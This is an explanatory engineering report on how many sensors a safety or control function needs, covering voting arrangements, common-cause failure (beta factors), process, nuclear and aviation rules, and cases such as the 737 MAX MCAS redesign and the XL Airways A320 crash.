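A fault tolerance of zero means that one sensor may be enough, even for a function meant to prevent an accident. The rules can allow an emergency shutdown at SIL 2 to depend on one transmitter, because the plant rarely needs the shutdown, and normally only after something else has failed.

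Fault tolerance depends on how many sensors a function needs as well as how many it has. *Concepts and Requirements*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), explains that a function that needs M of its N sensors can lose N − M of them. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting therefore tolerates one failure. A pair of sensors that must both call for a shutdown tolerates none, the same as a single sensor. The minimum fault tolerance applies separately to the sensors, the logic and the final devices, so a second sensor doesn't make up for a missing second valve.

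Engineers also have to show by calculation that the function is reliable enough, but Iddir (2015) explains that these calculations are very uncertain, partly because of doubts about the failure data. The minimum number of sensors stops a designer from using an optimistic failure rate to justify removing one.

The minimum number of sensors can depend on the method used to calculate it. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, has an alternative method based on the share of an instrument's failures that are either harmless or detected. In NTNU's example, this share is 85% for a smart sensor, so SIL 2 requires a fault tolerance of one, which means at least two sensors. The method that doesn't use this share requires extensive field data, so a designer who wants a single sensor at SIL 2 should have good records of how that type of sensor fails in similar service.

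### What the process rules leave to the control system

These minimums apply only to safety instrumented functions. The cooled reactor's temperature controller is an ordinary control function, so it can run on one transmitter without violating IEC 61511, even if a false reading could burst the vessel. The standard addresses that danger by letting designers claim very little risk reduction from ordinary control systems.

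The standard requires a hazard study to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The earlier estimate for the reactor's thermocouple and transmitter was one undetected failure in 1,100 years. The study must use a failure rate at least 100 times higher, and that rate also has to cover the controller, the valve and mistakes such as a wrongly entered range. Engineers who count an ordinary control system as protection can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

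Suppose the reactor's owner will accept a burst vessel no more than once in 10,000 years. If the control system could cause a burst every 11 years, a protective function has to stop all but about one in 900. That is SIL 2 in low demand, so the minimum fault tolerance is zero. The plant could comply with two transmitters, one for control and one for protection, as long as the whole protective function, including its valve, is reliable enough. If the owner wanted no more than one burst in 100,000 years, the function would have to be SIL 3, which requires at least two protective sensors.

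The two transmitters must do separate jobs. Protection should be independent of whatever causes the accident, so it normally has its own sensors, logic and final devices. Lundteigen describes a practical compromise in which two shutdown systems share a valve but each has its own solenoid, the electrically operated device that makes the valve close. This is much easier to defend than sharing a sensor, because the systems still make their decisions separately.

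The redundancy minimums cover control functions that also serve as the protection, as in railway signalling. NTNU notes that a dangerous failure in such a function leads to a hazardous event almost immediately. This explains why SIL 2 requires a fault tolerance of one in continuous use but zero in low-demand use.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies less on failure rates. Under the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, no single failure may stop the reactor's protection system from working. Several failures from the same cause count as one. This single-failure criterion applies to the protection system, so an ordinary control loop can still have one sensor.

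Detailed requirements come from standards by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) lists the editions that the regulations adopt. Which one applies depends partly on when a plant was licensed. Some plants still follow IEEE 279, from 1968 or 1971, while others follow the 1991 edition of its successor, IEEE 603. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition.

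The NRC may also loosen its approach more broadly. Power Magazine reports that a proposed rule from July 2026 combines 17 changes, including more use of risk-based alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. The single-failure criterion is one such requirement, though this doesn't mean the NRC intends to drop it.

### When control and protection share a sensor

Engineers have had to think hard about shared sensors in nuclear plants because many plants were built with them. *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector for Northern States Power* (Erin and Adams, 1988) describes the arrangement at Prairie Island, which has two Westinghouse reactors. The plant's steam generators use heat from the reactors to boil water. If a steam generator runs dry, it can no longer carry heat away, so the protection system shuts the reactor down when two of three sensors show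 a very low water level. The control system that feeds water to the steam generator takes its level signal from the same sensors.

When control and protection share a sensor, they use the same water-level reading, so the plant can run with a comfortable margin and fewer unnecessary shutdowns. Technicians also have fewer instruments to calibrate.

Now suppose the sensor feeding the controller fails and shows a high level. The controller cuts the water supply, and the real level falls. The reactor needs to shut down, but the failed sensor still shows a high level and will never vote for a shutdown. Both of the other sensors now have to work, because the fault that caused the emergency also used up the protection system's only spare sensor.

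Electrical isolation stops a short circuit in the control system from damaging the protection system, but it doesn't stop the false level reading. That reading is an electrically normal signal, so it passes through the isolation.

Under the nuclear rule, if a shared failure triggers an emergency, the remaining protection channels must still meet the full redundancy requirements, so they must be able to survive another failure. Two remaining sensors cannot do that if both have to vote.

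A fourth sensor solves the problem because two good ones are left even after a second failure. Another solution is to stop the first failure from causing the emergency. Prairie Island chose a median selector, which sends the controller the middle of the three readings. If one sensor jumps to 100%, the controller gets one of the two good readings and keeps the water flowing. The fault still removes one vote, but it no longer creates the need for a shutdown.

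The same method would work on the cooled reactor. If three transmitters read 70, 85 and 85 °C, the controller uses 85 °C and leaves the cooling valve alone, without having to identify which transmitter is wrong.

Erin and Adams acknowledge that the separation between control and protection now depends on the selector picking the right signal, so its design includes self-checks and lets technicians test it while the plant is running. The selector can't correct the error if two sensors are wrong in the same direction, because the middle reading is then wrong too.

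Two sensors can go wrong together for ordinary reasons. Pressure and level transmitters often connect to the process through a thin tube, and two transmitters on the same tube will both misread if it blocks. A post on an engineers' forum, *dp flow & gage xmtrs sharing impulse line*, quotes a rule that applies the nuclear reasoning to this tube. Under the rule, safety and non-safety instruments should share a tube only if its failure can't both cause the dangerous condition and block the protection against it.

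### Three shared sensors in a process plant

Some process plants now use the same three sensors for median control and for 2oo3 protection. In *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value*, Dowell (2021) points out that this breaks the basic principle of independence in IEC 61511 and calculates how much harm it does.

His model follows the three sensors as they fail, are repaired and are tested yearly. Each fails dangerously about once in 60 years. He assumes that 80% of these failures are drift that comparing the sensors would reveal, and that technicians repair detected faults within 72 hours. The model also includes calibration mistakes that affect two or three sensors at once.

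Dowell finds that the sensors would be unable to trigger a shutdown about 0.06% of the time, which is good enough for the sensor part of a SIL 1 or SIL 2 function. As a control input, the group fails about once in 900 years, far less often than a single sensor. His conditions include the 72-hour repairs. A shutdown also has to put the control loop in manual with its output at zero, so the controller can't counteract the shutdown.

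These results are reassuring for an emergency that starts elsewhere, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, but less so for one the sensors cause. If two of the three sensors on the cooled reactor read low together, the controller closes the cooling valve and the shutdown vote fails at the same moment. On Dowell's figures, that could happen about once in 900 years, with no further safeguard in place.

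The alternative is one control sensor and three separate protective sensors. The control sensor fails about once in 60 years, but the protective sensors would miss only about one in 1,800 of those failures, so an unprotected sensor failure would occur less than once in 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that no common cause affects all four sensors, and it leaves out the logic and the valves. Even so, for faults that start in the sensors, a single control sensor with separate protection is much safer than three good sensors doing both jobs.

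Shared sensors can still be reasonable when the plant has other protection, such as a pressure relief device that needs no sensor. But a plant that switches from separate to shared sensors to save money should check this case specifically, because average reliability figures don't show it.

### Five questions for any function

An engineer deciding whether a function can keep its unvoted measurement can ask:

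1. How bad is the worst outcome if the reading is false and nobody steps in?
2. Does the function have enough authority to cause that outcome, including through repeated commands?
3. How much time would people have to step in, and is there evidence that they would manage it?
4. Would independent protection, with its own sensor, logic and final device, stop the harm in time?
5. Would anything reveal a wrong reading that the electronics still mark as good?

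One sensor is fine if the worst outcome is a nuisance or a spoiled batch. It is also fine for control if the function can't move the equipment far enough to do serious harm, or if independent protection reliably stops it from doing so. Time to respond and the ability to detect a failure help only when both are present. Where people could die, they are a weak reason to keep one sensor unless there is good evidence for both.

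No regulator publishes these questions as a single test, but most of them come from existing rules. The severity question comes from aviation rules, and the independence question comes from process and nuclear rules. The questions about time and detectability draw on the FAA's treatment of crew action and latent failures. The FAA also lists limits on the effects of a failure among its safe-design techniques, but none of the three industries uses authority as a general test of how many sensors a function needs. The authority question and the method of combining the answers are this report's synthesis and have no legal force. A rule that requires redundancy still applies even if the answers to these questions are favorable.

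MCAS fails on every question. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle is less clear-cut, because it does much better on time and detectability in cruise than on approach. An engineer who considered only cruise would have wrongly concluded that a single sensor was acceptable.

The cooled reactor also fails as it stands. A mechanical stop on the cooling valve might change the answer to the second question, but independent protection would be more dependable. A second thermocouple, with its own logic, could trigger a shutdown that stops the feed and opens a separate cooling valve. The reactor could then keep its single control transmitter. The shutdown would have to act early, though, because stopping the feed does not remove the unreacted material already in the vessel.

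## Choosing the number of sensors and the voting rule

The cooled reactor's shutdown function could use one, two or three temperature sensors, but more sensors are not always safer. A protective function can miss a real emergency or shut down a plant that was running safely. Extra sensors make one of these errors rarer, but with some voting rules they make the other more common than with a single sensor.

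Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* uses an electrical circuit to explain the four usual arrangements. Current flows while the plant runs, and a break in the current shuts the plant down. Each sensor controls a switch that opens when the sensor detects danger. If the switch's contacts weld together, it can't open, which is a dangerous failure. If a wire comes loose, the current stops even though no sensor has detected danger, which engineers call a safe failure.

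A single switch (1oo1) tolerates neither a welded contact nor a loose wire. Two switches in series give 1oo2, because either can break the current. This circuit still works if one switch welds shut, but it has two wires that can come loose and break the current. Two switches in parallel give 2oo2, because current flows until both open. This circuit tolerates one loose wire, but a single weld disables the protection. The 2oo3 circuit is more complicated, with two contacts for each sensor, but it tolerates one fault of either kind.

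### Missed emergencies and false shutdowns

Suppose a sensor develops dangerous failures that nothing detects at a rate of *λ* per hour, and technicians test it every *T* hours. Right after a test, the sensor works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is about *λt*, as long as that number is small. An emergency can come at any moment between tests, so engineers take the average over the interval:

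(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2

This is the average probability of failure on demand, a demand being any event that requires the protective function to act. The other arrangements follow in the same way:

- A 1oo2 pair misses the emergency only if both sensors have failed. The chance of that is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3.
- A 2oo2 pair misses it if either sensor has failed. The chance is about 2*λt*, which averages *λT*.
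- A 2oo3 group misses it if at least two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3(*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)².

Let *λ*ₛ be the rate at which a sensor fails by signaling a shutdown without cause, and *R* the hours technicians need to notice and repair the failure. One sensor causes false shutdowns at a rate of *λ*ₛ, and a 1oo2 pair at 2*λ*ₛ. With 2oo2, either sensor can fail first (2*λ*ₛ), and the other has to fail before the first is repaired (*λ*ₛ*R*), which gives 2*λ*ₛ²*R*. With 2oo3, any of the three can fail first (3*λ*ₛ) and either of the remaining two can fail before the repair (2*λ*ₛ*R*), which gives 6*λ*ₛ²*R*.

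A realistic value for *λ* depends on the instrument. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, counted 112 dangerous undetected failures in about 62 million hours of transmitter operation at six Norwegian oil and gas installations, or 1.8 per million hours overall. The rate was 4.4 for level transmitters and about 0.2 for temperature transmitters. The table uses a reasonable round figure of one failure per million hours for both kinds of failure, with yearly tests (8,760 hours) and 72-hour repairs.

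| Rule | Chance of missing an emergency | Result | False shutdown rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *λT*/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ (1 in 230) | *λ*ₛ | once in 114 years |
| 1oo2 | (*λT*)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 39,000) | 2*λ*ₛ | once in 57 years |
| 2oo2 | *λT* | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (1 in 114) | 2*λ*ₛ²*R* | once in 790,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (*λT*)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 13,000) | 6*λ*ₛ²*R* | once in 260,000 years |

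Kenexis shows the same pattern for a much poorer sensor, which misses 3.3% of emergencies on its own. Adding a second sensor in 1oo2 cuts that rate about 24-fold, compared with 170-fold in the table, so the calculated benefit of redundancy is proportionally smaller for worse sensors.

A plant may have 50 such functions. If all of them used 1oo2 sensors, each causing a false shutdown once in 57 years, the plant would shut down unnecessarily about every 14 months. Each shutdown loses production, and restarting a plant has risks. This is why 2oo3 is popular despite its cost. Kenexis nevertheless recommends a single sensor wherever one can meet both targets, because it is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to maintain.

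To meet the owner's target of one burst in 10,000 years, the reactor's protective function can miss at most one in 900 dangerous upsets. A single sensor tested yearly misses one in 230, which exceeds that limit even without counting the logic or the valve. Testing every two months would reduce the sensor's misses to about one in 1,400. But with the component-by-component estimate of 0.1 failures per million hours, the same sensor tested yearly would miss only about one in 2,300, which is within the limit. The minimum fault tolerance for SIL 2 permits one sensor here, but whether the calculation also permits it depends on which failure rate the engineer accepts.

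A failure that stops a system is "safe" only where stopping is safe. With MCAS, a missed activation would have left the pilots with lighter control forces near a stall, while a false one could bring down the aircraft, so 2oo2 is the natural choice for such a function. Using 1oo2 would have been worse than Boeing's single sensor, because either of two sensors could then have triggered MCAS.

### When the false reading starts the accident

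The table covers emergencies that have some other cause and that the sensor only has to detect. In the reactor's control loop, the false reading itself starts the emergency, because the controller begins to close the cooling valve as soon as the reading drops. A yearly test will almost always come too late, so the relevant measure is the transmitter's failure rate. One failure per million hours is 8.8 × 10⁻³ failures a year, or one in 114 years.

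Now add a protective function with one sensor of its own. NTNU gives the accident rate as the rate of demands multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand:

8.8 × 10⁻³ × 4.4 × 10⁻³ = 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year

With separate transmitters, the accident rate is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 26,000 years, counting only accidents that begin with the control transmitter and assuming that the logic and valves work. If the two functions share one transmitter, the protection fails in every one of these emergencies, and the accident rate stays at 8.8 × 10⁻³ a year, about 230 times as frequent as with separate transmitters. An engineer who multiplies the two figures without noticing the shared sensor will wrongly get 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ for this design too.

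NTNU's simple multiplication works only for brief emergencies because it leaves out failures during the emergency. In NTNU's example, a fire pump fails to start in 2% of fires, and the chance that it breaks down during a three-hour fire adds another 3%. The reactor would also need cooling for hours after a shutdown. This adds almost nothing to the sensor's risk, since ten hours at one failure per million hours is a 1 in 100,000 chance, but it could matter a lot for a pump.

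### One cause, several sensors

All these figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several redundant sensors together, as when a technician enters the same wrong measuring range in all three. Engineers usually account for this with the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a sensor's failures that affect all the redundant sensors at once. The failure rate *λ* then splits into an independent part, (1 − *β*)*λ*, and a shared part, *βλ*.

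Take three transmitters that feed the reactor's controller through a median selector. The median goes wrong when two of them are wrong in the same direction. Comparing the readings reveals the first fault, and technicians repair it within 72 hours. For independent failures, the rate at which a second transmitter fails before that repair is at most:

6*λ*² × 72 = 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

With *β* at 5%, common-cause failures occur at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 100 times as often as coincident independent failures. They account for nearly all the remaining risk and limit the improvement over a single transmitter to a factor of about 1/*β*, or 20.

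| *β* | Median goes wrong | Improvement over one transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | once in 260,000 years | 2,300-fold |
| 1% | once in 11,000 years | 96-fold |
| 5% | once in 2,300 years | 20-fold |
| 15% | once in 760 years | 7-fold |

Dowell's figures for median control, which amount to a 15-fold improvement, fit this pattern.

Faster repairs would help very little, since they affect only the independent failures. Even if nobody acted on a disagreement until the yearly test, the improvement at a *β* of 5% would fall only from 20-fold to 13-fold. In this model, a fourth or fifth identical transmitter would hardly help either.

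Common causes also narrow the gap between the voting rules in missed emergencies, because they add *βλT*/2 to the chance of a miss for both 1oo2 and 2oo3. With yearly tests and *β* at 5%, a 1oo2 pair misses about one emergency in 4,100 and a 2oo3 group one in 3,500. 2oo3 therefore misses about a fifth more than 1oo2, compared with three times as many in the table of independent failures. The third sensor mainly reduces false shutdowns, which happen about once in 2,300 years for 2oo3 and once in 58 years for 1oo2 if 5% of the failures that cause them are also shared.

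Separate protection also loses much of its advantage if its sensor is the same type as the control sensor. If 5% of the control transmitter's failures also disable the protective sensor, these shared failures cause 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, over ten times the 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ from independent failures, for a total of about one accident in 2,100 years. Three identical transmitters with a median selector and no protection would do about as well against sensor faults. The earlier argument for one control sensor with separate protection assumed that no common cause affected both, which takes some effort to achieve.

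### Where beta values come from

Engineers often get *β* from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as the separation between sensors and the training of technicians. The answers add up to a score, and a table converts the score into a value between 1% and 10% for sensors. A similar method from 1987 gave values up to 30%. Hauge and colleagues find the IEC checklist too coarse, because an engineer can improve the separation between two sensors without changing the result.

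To get values from real equipment, Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records with staff from the six installations. Many multiple failures had never been logged as common-cause failures, even when the same fault had appeared in repeated tests. Of the 112 dangerous undetected transmitter failures, 32 were part of common-cause events. Hauge and colleagues suggest a *β* of 15% for process transmitters, compared with 6% in the 2013 edition of the data handbook that the Norwegian industry uses.

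The 15% figure is much less certain than it looks. Among 346 level transmitters, there were 41 single failures and three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing the 13 shared failures by all 54 failures gives 24%. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method, which accounts for how much of each group failed, gives 18%, but the researchers had to assume groups of nine because the records don't show which transmitters worked together. Without the nine-transmitter event, the first two methods both give 9%.

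The count includes transmitters that failed from the same cause but served different safety functions, which probably makes *β* too high for one voted group. It excludes failures from the same cause that appeared at different times, such as ice in the connecting tubes of five level transmitters, and this makes *β* too low. The estimates also varied widely between installations, from 5% at one site to 40% at another for shutdown valves, which have the most data.

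There is even less evidence for the cooled reactor. The study's 369 temperature transmitters had only three dangerous undetected failures and no common-cause events, so Hauge and colleagues gave them the same 15% as the others. The next edition of the handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws on operating experience from 54 facilities, but its *β* values come from this study of six.

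The basic model also assumes that every common cause disables all the sensors, which is often wrong. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 178 common-cause events in redundant level measurement, pooled from nuclear plants in nine countries. Most left at least some sensors impaired but working. In 10 events every redundant sensor failed, and in 32 at least two failed but not all.

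A voting rule that needs only one good sensor could have tolerated those 32 events, but in a group of three, two failures defeat both 2oo3 voting and a median. Ottermo and colleagues therefore define *β* for a pair of sensors and multiply it by a correction factor for larger groups. If every common cause hit exactly two of the three sensors, any of three pairs could fail, so a median would fail three times as often as the basic model predicts. With *β* at 5%, the improvement would be about sevenfold instead of twentyfold.

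Better methods may come from the nuclear industry. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines one that builds the causes of failure into the estimate. For now, an engineer can run the calculation at both 5% and 15%. If a design passes at only one of them, the decision depends on the true value, which is unknown.

### XL Airways 888T

The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. In 2008, two of them failed together on an aircraft that XL Airways Germany had leased from Air New Zealand and was about to return. On 24 November, workers in Perpignan rinsed dust off the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors. The maintenance manual calls for adhesive tape over the gaps around them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation. Water got into at least two of the sensors and stayed there.

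Three days later, two XL Airways pilots and one from Air New Zealand flew the aircraft to check its systems, with four other people on board. In cruise at about 32,000 feet, the water froze, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck within two minutes of each other, both at about 4 degrees and less than half a degree apart. That was the correct angle for cruise, so all three sensors agreed and no comparison between them could have exposed the fault. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning, according to the investigators' findings, which the aviation writer James Albright reproduces.

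One check on the list tested the automatic protections that stop an A320 from stalling. The pilots were to slow the aircraft until the protections activated. Airbus's manual required at least 10,000 feet for this, but air traffic control had refused the crew's request to manoeuvre, and the pilots were fitting the checks in where they could. They slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, on the way back to Perpignan.

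As the speed dropped, the true angle of attack rose, and only sensor 3 followed it. The two frozen sensors still agreed with each other, so the system, like any that follows the majority, rejected sensor 3 as faulty, and the protections never activated. Taking the median would have failed in the same way.

The captain held his sidestick fully back until sensor 3 set off the stall warning at 99 knots. He applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit. The flight controls then switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and nobody responded to the message to trim by hand. The nose rose more than 50 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

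The investigators blamed the loss of control on the improvised test as well as on the blocked sensors. The crew had no training for such flights, and they relied on the protection during the test meant to show whether it worked. In ordinary flight, a missing protection might have done no harm. The crew also missed a clue that had nothing to do with voting. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from its takeoff weight and the fuel it had burned. The estimates differed, and a message to check the weight appeared.

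The stall warning came closest to working of all the systems involved, because sensor 3 could trigger it alone. It makes sense for a warning to need fewer votes than an action, because a false warning is a nuisance, while a falsely triggered protection takes control away from the pilots.

Ice can also disable several sensors in a way that the flight control system detects. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the system rejected the resulting data, as its designers intended. On the A320, the system did not reject the two faulty sensors because they had stuck at nearly the same believable value. Detecting a common-cause failure does not guarantee survival, however, as all 228 people on flight 447 died.

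### Making the sensors less alike

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature that lets one cause affect several sensors. On the A320, the root cause was water, and the coupling factor was that one careless rinse reached several identical sensors. Removing the root cause is often cheaper, and a few strips of tape would probably have kept the water out. But nobody can foresee every root cause, so designers also try to make redundant sensors less alike by varying their technology, location, or supplier, or when they are maintained and by whom.

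The common-cause events in transmitters give some idea of which differences matter. The remedies in the last column are judgements based on the causes that Hauge and colleagues list.

| What went wrong | Sensors that failed | Most promising difference |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring principle unsuited to the application | 9 level | Technology |
| Wrong values in the data sheet | 2 level | People |
| Unclear measuring principle and wrong calibration | 5 pressure | Technology or people |
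| Blocked connecting tubes | 3 pressure | Location |
| Measuring range set up backwards | 3 pressure | People and timing |
| Actual flow lower than the designers assumed | 4 flow | Technology |
| Unstable readings in the cold | 2 flow | Location or technology |

Sensors that use different measuring principles fail for different reasons, so mixing technologies is the broadest defence against shared failures. It helps most with level measurement, where a change in the liquid's density can make every transmitter of the same type read wrong at once. Hauge and colleagues expect less benefit for pressure transmitters because they behave more predictably. They also warn that each extra type of device gives technicians less practice with the others, which can lead to new mistakes. In the reactor, a thermocouple could work alongside a resistance thermometer, which measures how a metal's electrical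 resistance changes with temperature. The two age differently, but both read low if they sit half out of the same pocket.

Mounting the sensors in separate pockets would protect against a badly seated probe, and connecting them through separate tubes would protect against a blockage. However, sensors in different places may correctly give different readings. The temperature at the top and bottom of a poorly stirred vessel can differ by several degrees, so engineers have to allow a larger disagreement before treating it as a fault, and smaller errors then go unnoticed.

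**Supplier.** Buying from a second manufacturer protects against a bad batch or a software error in one product. This is easy to specify, but none of the events in the table clearly shows a need for it. Chatri and colleagues likewise find that when every redundant component fails, the main causes are human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing defects. Two manufacturers may also buy the same sensing element from a third. The best reason to use two is the risk of a shared software error. In the nuclear database, five of the ten common-cause events in digital control equipment disabled every redundant unit, although ten events are too few for a firm conclusion.

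**Maintenance timing.** If a technician calibrates three transmitters on the same morning with the same faulty reference, all three will be wrong but will agree. When the calibrations are months apart, the first miscalibrated transmitter will disagree with the other two before they are calibrated. Staggering also shortens the time a shared fault stays hidden, because two sensors that are each tested once a year can be tested six months apart, so that one is tested every six months. If technicians always check the other sensor immediately after finding a fault in one, the common-cause part of the probability of missing an emergency falls by half, from *βλT*/2 to *βλT*/4, with no new hardware. Staggered tests would not have helped the A320, because the same rinse reached several of its sensors on the same day.

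The reactor benefits most from making the protection sensors different from the control transmitter, since they protect against its failure. Suppose the plant keeps its one control thermocouple, adds a 1oo2 pair of resistance thermometers in separate pockets, and has different technicians calibrate the pair at a different time of year. If this reduces the *β* between control and protection from 5% to 1%, accidents that start with the control transmitter would occur about once in 11,000 years. That is nearly all of the owner's limit of one burst in 10,000 years, before counting accidents that start with a stuck valve or a failed controller. The IEC checklist gives no value below 1% for sensors. If engineers can size a pressure relief device for this reaction, it would probably protect the reactor more than another thermometer would.

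## Deciding what happens when sensors disagree

Sensors that differ in type, location and maintenance will eventually disagree, so designers have to choose the system's response in advance. The choice is hardest with two sensors, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault.

Suppose the cooled reactor's controller has two transmitters that both read 85 °C, and then one drops to 70 °C. That transmitter may have failed, or the contents may have cooled while the other transmitter stuck. The table shows the main responses, assuming the cooling valve is half open at the start.

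| Response | Value the controller uses | What the cooling valve does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the control off | None | Goes to its resting position, open or closed | Nothing regulates the temperature |
| Hold the last agreed value | 85 °C | Stays half open | The controller ignores later changes |
| Average the readings | 77.5 °C | Closes by 7.5 percentage points at once and 7.5 more every ten minutes | The false reading still moves the valve |
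| Take the safer extreme | 85 °C | Stays half open for now | A sensor that fails high causes overcooling |
| Take the median | 85 °C, if a third transmitter reads 85 °C | Stays half open | Two readings have no middle |
| Hand over to a person | None | Stays where it is until somebody moves it | The person needs time and other evidence |

Averaging two transmitters' readings only halves the error when one is wrong. If one always reads 15 °C low, the average reaches 85 °C when the contents are at 92.5 °C and, by the earlier rule of thumb, giving off almost 70% more heat than at 85 °C. If one drops to 0 °C, which is still a valid signal, the controller closes the valve almost completely at once and closes it fully in under two minutes.

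Using the safer extreme reading works if one direction is clearly more dangerous. For the reactor, that is the higher reading. The controller then ignores a false reading of 70 °C, but if a transmitter fails and reads 120 °C, the controller opens the valve from 50% to 85% at once. The vessel overcools and unreacted material builds up, so this response should also stop the feed.

Holding the last value is useful for buying a little time. The longer it lasts, the more the real temperature can change unseen.

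### When a function can simply switch off

Switching off the automated function is the simplest response, but it is safe only if the larger system can do without it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that let the 737 MAX fly again, makes this distinction. A system that an aircraft needs at all times must keep working after a single failure, but a system may stop working if the aircraft can still fly and land safely without it. The FAA puts MCAS in the second group.

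Some people who commented on the rule, including the Families of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, asked why the MAX has MCAS at all if it is safe without it. The FAA answered that an aircraft has to meet the full handling rules when everything works, but after a failure it only has to be capable of continued safe flight and landing. The same standard applies to a twin-engine airliner that loses an engine. Without MCAS, the pilots of a MAX near a stall could still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. European regulators flight-tested the aircraft and confirmed that it stays stable when MCAS is lost, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

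How to combine two sensors also depends on what the function is for. Bergstra and Burgess (2020) point out in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* that "using both sensors" has no clear meaning until somebody decides which failure to prevent. Requiring both sensors to agree (2oo2) suits MCAS if it only adjusts how the controls feel. If it existed to prevent stalls, a high angle-of-attack reading from either sensor should be enough to activate it.

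The reactor's cooling is the opposite case, because the reaction keeps producing heat whether or not the controller is working. A valve that closes when the control switches off would cause the accident, and even one that opens fully may not be enough if the contents are already too hot. A safe response to a sensor disagreement has to keep removing heat, for example by triggering the protective shutdown, which has its own cooling valve.

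### The redesigned MCAS

In the redesigned MCAS, each of the aircraft's two flight control computers receives both angle-of-attack readings. If two valid readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also disables Speed Trim, the wider function that contains MCAS and adjusts the stabilizer as the airspeed changes.

The FAA explains that Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' own tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage when the flaps are up. The threshold has to allow for normal differences between working sensors while still stopping a false reading from triggering MCAS. The errors on both accident flights were far larger than 5.5 degrees.

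Because the shutdown lasts for the rest of the flight, a faulty sensor that happens to agree with the other again cannot reactivate MCAS. The drawback is that a brief disturbance could also disable MCAS until landing, but the aircraft can fly without it. A light indicates to the pilots that the function has failed, and they don't need to take any action.

A second step handles smaller errors. The computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result, which starts at zero. Suppose the previous result was 4 degrees and one sensor reads a steady 4 while a fault makes the other swing between 1 and 7. Those readings are close enough to pass the comparison. An average would swing between 2.5 and 5.5 degrees, but the middle value stays at 4. Boeing added this step to handle this kind of false oscillation.

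The calculated value can rise only when both sensors read above it, and fall only when both read below it. A sensor that reads 5 degrees too high passes the comparison but can't trigger MCAS on its own.

Taking the middle of two sensor readings and the previous result would be dangerous on the reactor. If one transmitter sticks at 70 °C and the previous result was 85 °C, the contents could heat to 100 °C while the middle of 70, 85 and 100 stayed at 85. The method suits MCAS because comparing the two sensors limits how far apart their readings can get, and because a late or missed activation does little harm.

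Boeing also changed MCAS so that it activates only if the measured angle of attack rises from below its threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high when the flaps came up, so this condition alone would probably have kept MCAS inactive.

MCAS can now activate only once per high-angle event, moving the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. If the pilots use their trim switches, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can complete only what remains of the original command. Releasing the switches no longer resets it. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes the new MCAS as activating only once, but the limit applies to each event, so MCAS can activate again if the angle falls and then rises again.

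To limit the effect of repeated activations, the computer also compares the stabilizer's position with its position at the first activation. If the difference reaches a set limit, the computer disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect the stabilizer to reach this limit, but the limit would still reduce the damage if one of those changes failed.

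### Running on the one sensor left

Boeing chose a different response to a detected failure, such as a broken wire in a sensor's circuit. In that case, the computers receive only one valid reading, so they skip the comparison and the middle-value step, and MCAS keeps operating with the remaining sensor.

Regulators therefore allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading, even though its earlier reliance on one sensor had contributed to 346 deaths. They allowed this only for the rest of a flight on which the other sensor has failed and the electronics have detected the failure. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred, MCAS could make only a single command of up to 2.5 degrees.

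The FAA's reason is that this keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available after a detected failure. The benefit is modest, since the FAA also holds that the aircraft is safe without them, and switching both off would have been simpler. The improbability of a second failure also depends on the failures being independent, but a flock of birds could damage both sensors within seconds, breaking the wiring of one and bending the other. The limits on authority are a better argument for the design because they apply whatever the cause of the failure.

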